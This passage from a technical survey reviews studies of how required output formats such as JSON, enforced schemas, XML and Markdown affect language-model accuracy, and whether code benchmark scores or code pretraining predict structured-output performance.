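A required format could also change the answer itself. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested this on tasks whose answers could be right or wrong regardless of format, including school mathematics problems from GSM8K, joining the last letters of several words, and choosing a medical diagnosis from a list. The models answered in free text, in JSON requested by an instruction, with one field for reasoning and one for the answer, or in JSON mode, in which the provider's software enforces valid JSON.

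| Model and task | Free text | JSON by instruction | JSON mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, mathematics | 76.6% | 49.3% | 29.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, last letters | 56.7% | 25.2% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, mathematics | 89.3% | 89.2% | 47.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, last letters | 65.4% | 77.0% | 0.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, mathematics | 74.7% | 48.9% | 65.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, diagnosis | 41.6% | 60.3% | 84.9% |

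Tam and colleagues concluded that strict formats generally harm reasoning but can help with classification, perhaps because they narrow the choice of answers. The results for individual models did not always fit this pattern. Gemini's mathematics score did not fall when it was only instructed to use JSON, and Llama did better in JSON mode than with the instruction.

Much of the accuracy lost in JSON mode comes from the order of the fields. On the last-letter task, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer field before the reasoning field every time, so it had to answer before reasoning. A schema that puts the reasoning field first can prevent this.

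Invalid JSON probably explains other losses, although Tam and colleagues argue that parsing errors were not the main cause. With the JSON instruction, Claude 3 Haiku's score on mathematics fell from 86.5% to 23.4%, and 60% of its JSON answers could not be parsed. Llama's score fell 26 points, with a parsing error rate of 23%. Parsing errors were rare for Gemini and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Llama also lost 42 points on the last-letter task with almost no parsing errors, so the format must sometimes lower scores in another way.

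The paper also has results for GPT-4o-mini with a newer OpenAI feature that enforces a full schema. With the schema enforced, the model scored 2.9 points lower on mathematics than it did with free text, 1.1 lower on a task about tracking swapped objects, and 3.0 higher on the last-letters task. Rewording the prompt typically changed the free-text scores by about four points or more, so these differences are weak evidence of either harm or benefit.

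Kurt replied in *Say What You Mean* on behalf of .txt, which makes structured-generation software. Geng and colleagues summarize his argument as blaming the losses on poor prompts, too little context and badly designed schemas. Geng and colleagues then ran the three reasoning tasks on Llama 3.1 8B with Kurt's prompts, placing the reasoning field before the answer. With the Guidance engine, the mathematics score rose from 80.1% to 83.8%, and scores on the other two tasks rose by about three points each. The other three engines matched or beat the unconstrained model.

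This doesn't quite refute Tam and colleagues, because the two studies made different comparisons. Geng and colleagues describe the output of all three tasks as JSON, so they measured the effect of enforcing a format the model was already using. Tam and colleagues' largest claims are about the difference between JSON and free text. Using JSON could lower a model's accuracy, and enforcing the format could recover part of the loss.

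### Small models under a forced schema

Small models that run on a phone or laptop make more formatting mistakes, so enforcing the format could help them most. They may also be worse at solving a problem and following a format at the same time. Two studies from 2026 reached apparently opposite conclusions.

Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, gave 1,000 short problems to each of three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters. The problems involved arithmetic, letters, swapped objects, logic and tool calls. In one condition the prompt merely asked for JSON, and in another the engine enforced a schema that had room only for the answer:

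| | JSON by instruction | Enforced schema |
|---|---|---|
| Output fits the schema | 61.5% | 100.0% |
| Answer is right, in any format | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Answer is right and usable by a program | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Output fits the schema but is wrong | 49.5% | 88.9% |

The models gave fewer right answers under enforcement, but a program that accepted only valid records would have received nearly as many right answers with enforcement as without. On arithmetic, 32.2% of the answers were right without enforcement, but only 3.3% were both right and usable. The models had probably written out their working around the JSON, and the enforced schema left no room for that. The rise in valid but wrong answers matters more than the drop in right ones, because valid answers don't trigger a retry.

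SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters, became more accurate under enforcement, but the accuracy of Qwen2.5 3B, a larger model outside the main group, fell from 39.0% to 23.7%.

In Ray's second experiment, Qwen2.5 1.5B received 200 requests to schedule a meeting and had to return the details as a tool call. All its outputs were valid with and without enforcement, but enforcement lowered the share with the right details from 91.5% to 48.0%. In 102 of the 104 failures under enforcement, only the duration was wrong. For example, the model wrote 180 minutes when the request was for 30.

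Some interaction between this model, this engine and a field for whole numbers seems a more likely explanation than lost reasoning or a general loss of accuracy. The model only had to copy the duration from the prompt, and it almost always got the date, time, person and topic right. Ray repeated the main experiment on a second engine, with similar results for the two Qwen models, but reports the meeting task on only one engine, so the size of the drop may be particular to that setup.

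*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks, such as reading a receipt or calling a function. Enforcement again made all the output valid, but here the content also mostly improved. Llama 3.2 1B's content score rose from 0.771 to 0.986 with XGrammar, and Qwen3 0.6B's rose from 0.871 to 0.943.

The two studies score answers differently. Two of Chavan's models wrote the prices on a receipt as text instead of numbers, and their content score on that task was 0 without enforcement and 1 with it. They had apparently read the prices correctly in both cases, but invalid output scored 0. Ray's first measure gives credit for a right answer in the wrong format, so it can detect a loss that Chavan's can't. Chavan's tasks also required less reasoning, so a strict format had less to disrupt.

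Enforcement could not add a step that the model had missed. One task called for a web search followed by an email, but the schema required only one function call. Qwen3 0.6B wrote only the search, with or without enforcement, and scored 0.2. Losing 0.8 on one of 14 tasks lowers the average to 0.943, which accounts for the model's entire remaining shortfall. Chavan describes the remaining errors as a gap in meaning that depends on model size, but with so few tasks, the size of the gap is very uncertain.

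On the same task, Llama 3.2 1B made both calls under XGrammar. The body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5.", but it got full marks because the scorer checked only that the field was there.

One remedy is to let the model solve the problem in free text and then put the answer into JSON. Tam and colleagues found that this gave nearly the same scores as free text for most models. In a smaller test of four models, Ray measured 40.7% accuracy with this method, compared with 26.8% under an answer-only schema and 36.5% under one with a reasoning field. The extra step takes more time and can introduce copying errors.

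For larger models, the evidence is mixed. When Singh and colleagues turned on schema enforcement for three models on the 115 meeting transcripts, value accuracy rose by 3.3 and 2.2 points for two Gemini models and fell by 0.7 points for GPT-5.4. With so few transcripts, changes of this size could be due to chance. Tenckhoff and colleagues, using far more data, added enforcement to a prompt that already contained the schema. Across all their models, failed outputs fell from 1,597 to 18, but wholly correct records also fell slightly, from 7,791 to 7,646. GPT-4o already followed the format without enforcement, and its faulty records rose from 473 to 555 out of 995.

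## Whether code scores predict other structured-output scores

A developer who needs a model to write JSON records or database queries may find that its published scores are mostly for code. Two claims could justify relying on those scores. The ranking claim is that models that do well on code tend to do well on another format. The training claim is that training a model on code makes it better at the other format.

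Whether code scores predict JSON scores is a separate question from whether training on code improves JSON output. If larger models are better at everything, code and JSON scores will rise together even if training on code does nothing for JSON. And if training on code raised every model's JSON score by the same ten points, the models' ranking on JSON could still be unrelated to their ranking on code.

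### How to test each claim

Researchers can test the ranking claim by scoring many models on both formats and calculating the rank correlation, which is near 0 if the two orders are unrelated and negative if one tends to reverse the other. To test the training claim, they need to compare copies of a model that differ only in how much code they were trained on.

A high correlation may only reflect general quality. A partial correlation estimates what remains after allowing for this. If c is the code score, j the JSON score and g a score for general ability, it is

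(r_cj − r_cg × r_jg) / √((1 − r_cg²)(1 − r_jg²))

where r_cj is the ordinary correlation between code and JSON, and so on. Suppose code and JSON correlate at 0.8, and each correlates with general ability at 0.9. The partial correlation is then −0.01/0.19, or about −0.05, so the code score adds nothing to the general one. The raw correlation of 0.8 would still help a developer who had only the code score.

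Saturated scores, by contrast, can hide a real relationship. Suppose the true HumanEval scores of the leading models have a standard deviation of 1 point, and chance adds independent errors with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Only 1/(1 + 1.5²), or 31%, of the variance in the scores then reflects real differences. Even if code and JSON ability were perfectly correlated and the JSON score had no error, the observed correlation would be √0.31, or about 0.55. Adding much weaker models would raise the correlation, but mainly by adding differences in general quality.

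### Code scores against other code tasks

A limited search found no study that correlates code scores with JSON, SQL or function-call scores across many models. The closest evidence compares scores for writing a function with scores on other code-related tasks, and even these often diverge.

*TestGenEval* (2024), which has models write tests for real software, found a weak positive correlation between scores on its benchmark and on HumanEval. Gemma 9B wrote better tests than expected from its HumanEval score, and CodeLlama wrote worse ones. On another test-writing benchmark, Gemma 9B scored very low because it did not follow the required format, so that score is a poor measure of its ability to write tests.

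*CRUXEval* (2024) tests whether models can predict what a short program will return. Base models that scored higher on HumanEval tended to do better at this task. But several models, including WizardCoder and Phind, were trained on material written by GPT models and scored far higher than their base models on HumanEval, yet none was significantly better than Code Llama 34B at predicting outputs. Their extra training may have taught them to write short functions without improving their understanding of what code does. Leaked problems could also have raised their HumanEval scores, since Matton and colleagues found close matches to HumanEval problems in synthetic training data.

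*DevBench* (2026) measured correlations between kinds of coding task, using nine models in six languages. Scores on tasks that depend on understanding the code's purpose correlated at 0.74 with scores on continuing a pattern in existing code, but at only 0.16 with scores on using library functions. The correlations are based on 54 combinations of model and language, which contain less information than 54 separate models would.

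Beger and Dutta (2025), in *CoCoNUT*, found almost no correlation between how hard HumanEval problems were for Llama 3.1 70B to solve and how hard their reference solutions were for it to trace. They gave the model each reference solution and asked it to list, in order, the line numbers that Python would execute for a given input. They then ranked the problems once by how many tests the model's own solution failed and once by how closely its lists matched the lines Python actually executed. The rank correlations were between −0.09 and 0.06, depending on the prompt and the tests.

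The problems that were hard for Llama to solve were therefore not especially hard for it to trace. Of the problems it failed to trace, it had also failed to solve 17% to 20%, which is about what chance would produce, since it failed 19.6% of HumanEval overall. However, the roughly 80% of problems that it solved all tied for the fewest failed tests, which left little variation in the ranking to correlate.

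These correlations are about problem difficulty for one model, so they can't show whether models that write better code also trace it better. Beger and Dutta also tested other models and found that they ranked differently on tracing than on HumanEval. GPT-4o led Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on HumanEval, but it traced every test input correctly on at most 21% of the problems, compared with 47% for Gemini. Some of GPT-4o's errors came from listing function signatures as executed lines, despite instructions in the prompt not to.

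### C++, JSON and molecules from the same models

Two studies of constrained decoding score the same models on code and on other formats. Both use diffusion language models, which start with a row of blanks and fill them in over multiple steps, in any order. Using fewer steps is faster but causes more errors, because the model fills in more blanks at once.

Mündler, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars*, used 32 steps, and Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead-Then-Verify*, used 128. The models solved HumanEval problems in C++, extracted facts from text into JSON, and wrote molecules in SMILES, a notation in which ethanol is `CCO`. An output counted as valid if it fitted the grammar. It counted as correct if it passed the tests, for C++, or matched the reference answer, for JSON and SMILES. These are the results without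 constraints:

| Model | Steps | C++: valid | C++: correct | JSON: valid | JSON: correct | SMILES: valid | SMILES: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffuCoder 7B | 32 | 39.2% | 12.5% | 64.5% | 34.3% | 69.3% | 1.1% |
| Dream 7B | 32 | 40.5% | 6.6% | 22.7% | 7.4% | 67.7% | 0.6% |
| LLaDA 8B | 32 | 13.3% | 3.8% | 77.6% | 43.1% | 58.2% | 0.7% |
| Dream-Coder 7B | 32 | 11.0% | 3.7% | 73.4% | 44.3% | 73.1% | 3.4% |
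| DiffuCoder 7B | 128 | 79.9% | 37.2% | 89.9% | 52.0% | 70.1% | 0% |
| Dream 7B | 128 | 76.2% | 25.6% | 86.8% | 49.8% | 74.0% | 0% |
| LLaDA 1.5 | 128 | 78.2% | 17.2% | 86.0% | 45.5% | 62.3% | 0% |
| LLaDA 8B | 128 | 74.2% | 16.3% | 85.4% | 46.9% | 66.0% | 0% |

Three of the models appear in both studies. On C++, DiffuCoder came first, Dream second and LLaDA 8B third both times. On JSON, the order was the same at 128 steps, but at 32 steps LLaDA 8B came first and Dream last. A developer who used the C++ scores to choose a model for JSON would therefore have picked the best of the three at 128 steps but not at 32.

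The number of steps probably explains much of the change. Zhang and colleagues also ran Dream on JSON at several settings, and the share of correct records rose from 7.4% at 32 steps to 40.4% at 64 and 49.8% at 128. Dream's low JSON score in the earlier study therefore reflects the small number of steps more than its ability to extract the facts.

Each study covers only four models, so neither result is strong evidence about models in general. The rank correlation between correct C++ and correct JSON, calculated from the table, is −0.8 in the 2025 study and 0.8 in the 2026 one. If the two rankings were unrelated, a correlation at least that far from zero would still occur a third of the time.

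The four models' JSON scores originally differed mostly because some models wrote valid records more often than others. When the new decoding method in *Lookahead-Then-Verify* enforced the grammar, at least 99% of the JSON was valid, and the models' shares of correct records were nearly equal, from 54.1% to 55.2%. Most of the gap on C++ remained even when syntax errors were rare, with scores ranging from 19.1% to 38.1%.

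Adding two ordinary models gives similar results. When every model wrote one token at a time, without constraints, LLaDA 8B scored 26.2% on C++, Dream and Llama 3 8B both scored 37.8%, and Qwen2.5 7B scored 60.4%. On JSON, LLaDA scored 50.0%, Dream 54.8%, Llama 55.2% and Qwen 57.4%. The order is consistent, but Qwen's lead over Llama fell from 22.6 points on C++ to 2.2 on JSON, and a lead that small could easily be chance with only 272 tasks.

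Every model in the 2026 study scored zero on SMILES, so those scores can't be used to rank the models or be correlated with other scores. One reason is that the scoring required the same text as the reference, even though different strings can describe the same molecule, as `CCO` and `OCC` both do for ethanol. Mündler and colleagues converted equivalent notations to a standard form before comparing them, and the models still averaged about 1.5%. Most of the answers were therefore invalid or described the wrong molecule. Constraints made nearly all of the answers valid in both studies, but the models still generally failed to produce the right molecule.

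### Formats that carry the same content

JSON scores don't reliably predict scores on other data formats either. In *Structure-BiEval* (2026), 14 of 15 models did better on JSON than on XML, which marks each field with opening and closing tags. The drop on XML was 21.7% for MiniMax-M1-80k and 10.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2. The paper suggests that training on code has given models more exposure to JSON, but it compares already trained models, so it can't test this.

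In *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026), 43 of the 44 models produced the requested JSON wrapper at least 90% of the time. For YAML, a format often used for configuration files, 37 did, and 34 did for all five formats tested. These figures do not cover the wrapper's contents.

Sometimes a format's design matters more than how familiar it is. In *LatentMD*, Lee and Kang (2026) asked nine models for Markdown documents that contain code blocks, often with the whole document inside another code block. The same code fence opens and closes a block, so an inner fence can close the outer block too early. In 38.0% of the complete outputs from the main test, the content passed its checks but the block boundaries were wrong.

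Using a different mark for the outer block raised the share of outputs with correct boundaries from 7.2% to 37.0%. Python's triple quotes, which also look the same at both ends, caused similar errors. JSON did not, because its opening and closing brackets differ. The prompts were designed to provoke the fault, so these rates are weak evidence about everyday use, but the same model can handle nesting well in one format and badly in another.

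A change of format can also reverse the order of two models on the same problems. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, compared free text with JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, a language for typesetting documents. These are the shares of 500 competition mathematics problems that two small open models solved, without constrained decoding. The JSON and LaTeX figures are calculated from the paper's reported changes:

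| Model | Free text | JSON | LaTeX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 71.7% | 70.7% | 47.0% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 67.4% | 55.5% | 60.7% |

Nemotron led by 4 points in free text and 15 in JSON, but trailed by 14 in LaTeX. Three of the four closed models tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost little or nothing on average when the prompt merely asked for a format. So the effect of a format depends on the model, and for some recent models it may be too small to change a ranking.

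### Code inside JSON

A coding tool often needs a model's code as one field in a JSON record, along with a file name or an explanation. JSON stores text between double quotes on a single line, so the model has to write each line break as `\n` and put a backslash before each double quote in the code:

```json
{"code": "def greet(name):\n    return \"Hello, \" + name"}
```

The program is the same as it would be in an ordinary code block, so a test can change the format and leave the task alone. Paul Gauthier, who develops the coding assistant Aider, ran such a test in August 2024. Willison (2024), in *LLMs are bad at returning code in JSON*, gives the pass rates, each an average of five runs:

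| Model | Markdown | JSON | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.5% | 54.1% | −6.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder V2 | 60.6% | 51.1% | −9.5 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 60.0% | 59.6% | −0.4 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 60.8% | 57.6% | −3.2 |

The four models scored within a point of each other in Markdown but up to 8.5 points apart in JSON, where the model with the lowest Markdown score came first. The Markdown scores alone could not have predicted which model would score highest in JSON.

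Gauthier also tested the August version of GPT-4o with OpenAI's strict mode, which enforces a schema. The pass rate was 56.9%, compared with 57.6% for JSON without enforcement, though Willison notes that this difference may not be significant. Most of the loss was therefore already present without enforcement. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in open models on mathematics, science and logic, where asking for a format lowered scores by an average of 3.9 points and enforcing it lowered them by 1.6.

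Escaping quotes and line breaks is one plausible cause of the loss. Another may be that complex output formats take attention away from the programming. Aider's earlier *GPT code editing benchmarks* found that more complex formats made GPT models write worse code and follow the format less well.

A brief search found no repeat of the JSON test with newer models. Aider's later benchmark has 225 exercises and, according to Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot*, reports how often a model follows the required editing format separately from how often its code passes. This helps separate formatting failures from programming failures, but the benchmark does not give each model the same exercises in both Markdown and JSON. The results of *The Format Tax* make it plausible that the best current models no longer lose much by returning code in JSON, but none of its tasks involved writing code.

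### JSON in place of a rare query language

JSON can also make a task easier if it replaces code the model would otherwise have to write. Narasimhan (2026), in *Less Is More*, tested this with Joern, a tool that searches programs for patterns such as user input that reaches a database. Joern has its own query language, CPGQL, which is rare in training data.

In one condition, the model wrote the CPGQL query itself, with a syntax guide and examples in the prompt. In the other, it filled in a JSON record with fields such as the type of search, where the data starts and where it ends up. A conventional program then turned the record into a query. Both conditions used the same 20 tasks, and a result counted as correct if it matched that of the reference query:

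| Model | CPGQL: ran | CPGQL: correct | JSON: ran | JSON: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 98.3% | 43.3% | 100% | 58.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 30.0% | 100% | 55.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% | 31.7% | 65.0% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 30.0% | 53.3% | 35.0% |

The large Llama and the two small models all scored about 30% in CPGQL, but in JSON the large Llama scored 20 points higher than the small models. The small models' CPGQL queries almost always ran but usually returned the wrong results. In JSON, the small models mainly struggled to fit the schema. When their records did fit, the results were correct 54% of the time for Qwen 7B and 66% for Llama 8B, about as often as for the large models. The records that fit may have been for easier tasks, but constrained decoding could plausibly help these models, as Narasimhan suggests.

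For Qwen 72B, nearly all of the gain came from tasks that trace how data moves through a program, where the share of correct results rose from 33.3% to 71.4%. The JSON schema has fields for where the data starts and ends, so it already contains part of the solution. The program that builds the query was also written by hand to cover all 20 tasks. The comparison therefore measures the benefit of giving the model less to do as well as the effect of JSON.

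Each model attempted each task three times, but a gain of 15 points still amounts to only three tasks, and the small models' gains of 3 to 5 points amount to one task or less.

The results are consistent with Aider's because JSON had a different role in each test. Aider's model had to write the same program and also escape it, while in Narasimhan's test the JSON record replaced the program. A JSON score on one kind of task may therefore be a poor predictor of the score on the other.

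### What code in the training data changes

The best evidence on the training claim comes from models trained from scratch. In *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) trained small models (374 million parameters) on different mixtures of English text and GitHub code. In one series, they kept the total amount of data the same, so more code meant less English. In the other, they kept all the English and added code. They trained five models for each mixture.

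They then trained the models further on tasks such as turning a sentence into a logical form. For "A hedgehog ate the cake on the bed", the correct output is:

```text
eat(agent = hedgehog, theme = *cake(nmod.on = *bed))
```

This looks like a function call with named arguments, so it is the closest of these tasks to the formats in the earlier sections. The hardest test sentences used familiar phrases in new positions. For example, a model had seen phrases such as "on the mat" describe only the object of a sentence, and then had to handle one that described the subject.

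Models with more code in their training data did better on these sentences. The fitted line rises by 14.7 percentage points from no code to all code when the total amount of data is fixed, and by 16.5 when code is added to the English. The second series included mixtures of at most 50% code, so the fitted gain within the range tested is about 8 points. Models trained on the same total amount of data, all of it English, did worse, so extra data can't explain the whole gain.

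Petty and colleagues found that training on more code had almost no effect on how often the models' brackets balanced, which suggests that code didn't help just by teaching them to close brackets. The models instead got better at putting the right words in the right places. If the same holds for JSON, code training would improve the values more than the syntax. But balanced brackets are only a rough measure of valid output, and the models had already learned the output format from further training on the task.

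Training on more code also made the models worse at some tasks, including turning active English sentences into passive ones and answering general-knowledge questions. Petty and colleagues note that Aryabumi and colleagues reached similar conclusions with models of about 2.8 billion parameters. The models in both studies are very small by current standards.

English text may help with logical forms as much as code does. *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers* (2021) found that a model trained mostly on programming languages gained about as much on such tasks as models trained on natural language. This doesn't contradict the 2024 result, which came from varying a mixture of training data rather than comparing separate kinds of training. But it leaves open whether code is especially useful or just one useful kind of text.

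None of these experiments tested JSON extraction, SQL or function calls. The training claim therefore has some support for small models and logical forms, but almost none for the formats developers use most.

### Experiments that could settle it

To test the ranking claim well, researchers would give every model in a large set new code problems, SQL questions, function-call tasks and JSON extraction tasks. Each type of task would have to be hard enough that the models don't all score near the maximum and easy enough that they don't all score zero. Researchers would also need a general test without code or strict formats, so that they could calculate partial correlations that control for its scores. To separate errors of format from errors of content, they could record validity and correctness separately and also run each task in free text.

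By the usual approximation, a study would need about 48 models to detect a partial correlation of 0.4 four times out of five. Models from one developer tend to resemble each other, so 48 versions from a few families would not be enough. The most useful test for a developer would be whether adding the code score to the general score improves predictions of JSON, SQL or function-call scores for model families left out of the calculation.

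To test the training claim, researchers could take several copies of one partly trained model and continue training each on the same number of tokens. One group would get ordinary text, another programs, and a third programs plus JSON and SQL files. The third group is necessary because code collections from GitHub can include such files, so a gain on JSON might come from having seen JSON rather than programs. All the copies would then need the same training in following instructions, and each group would need several runs to measure chance variation.

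If copies of a model trained only on programs filled in more JSON values correctly than copies trained on ordinary text, then training on code would improve JSON output, at least for models of that size. If only the copies also trained on JSON files improved, the gain would more likely come from practice with the format.
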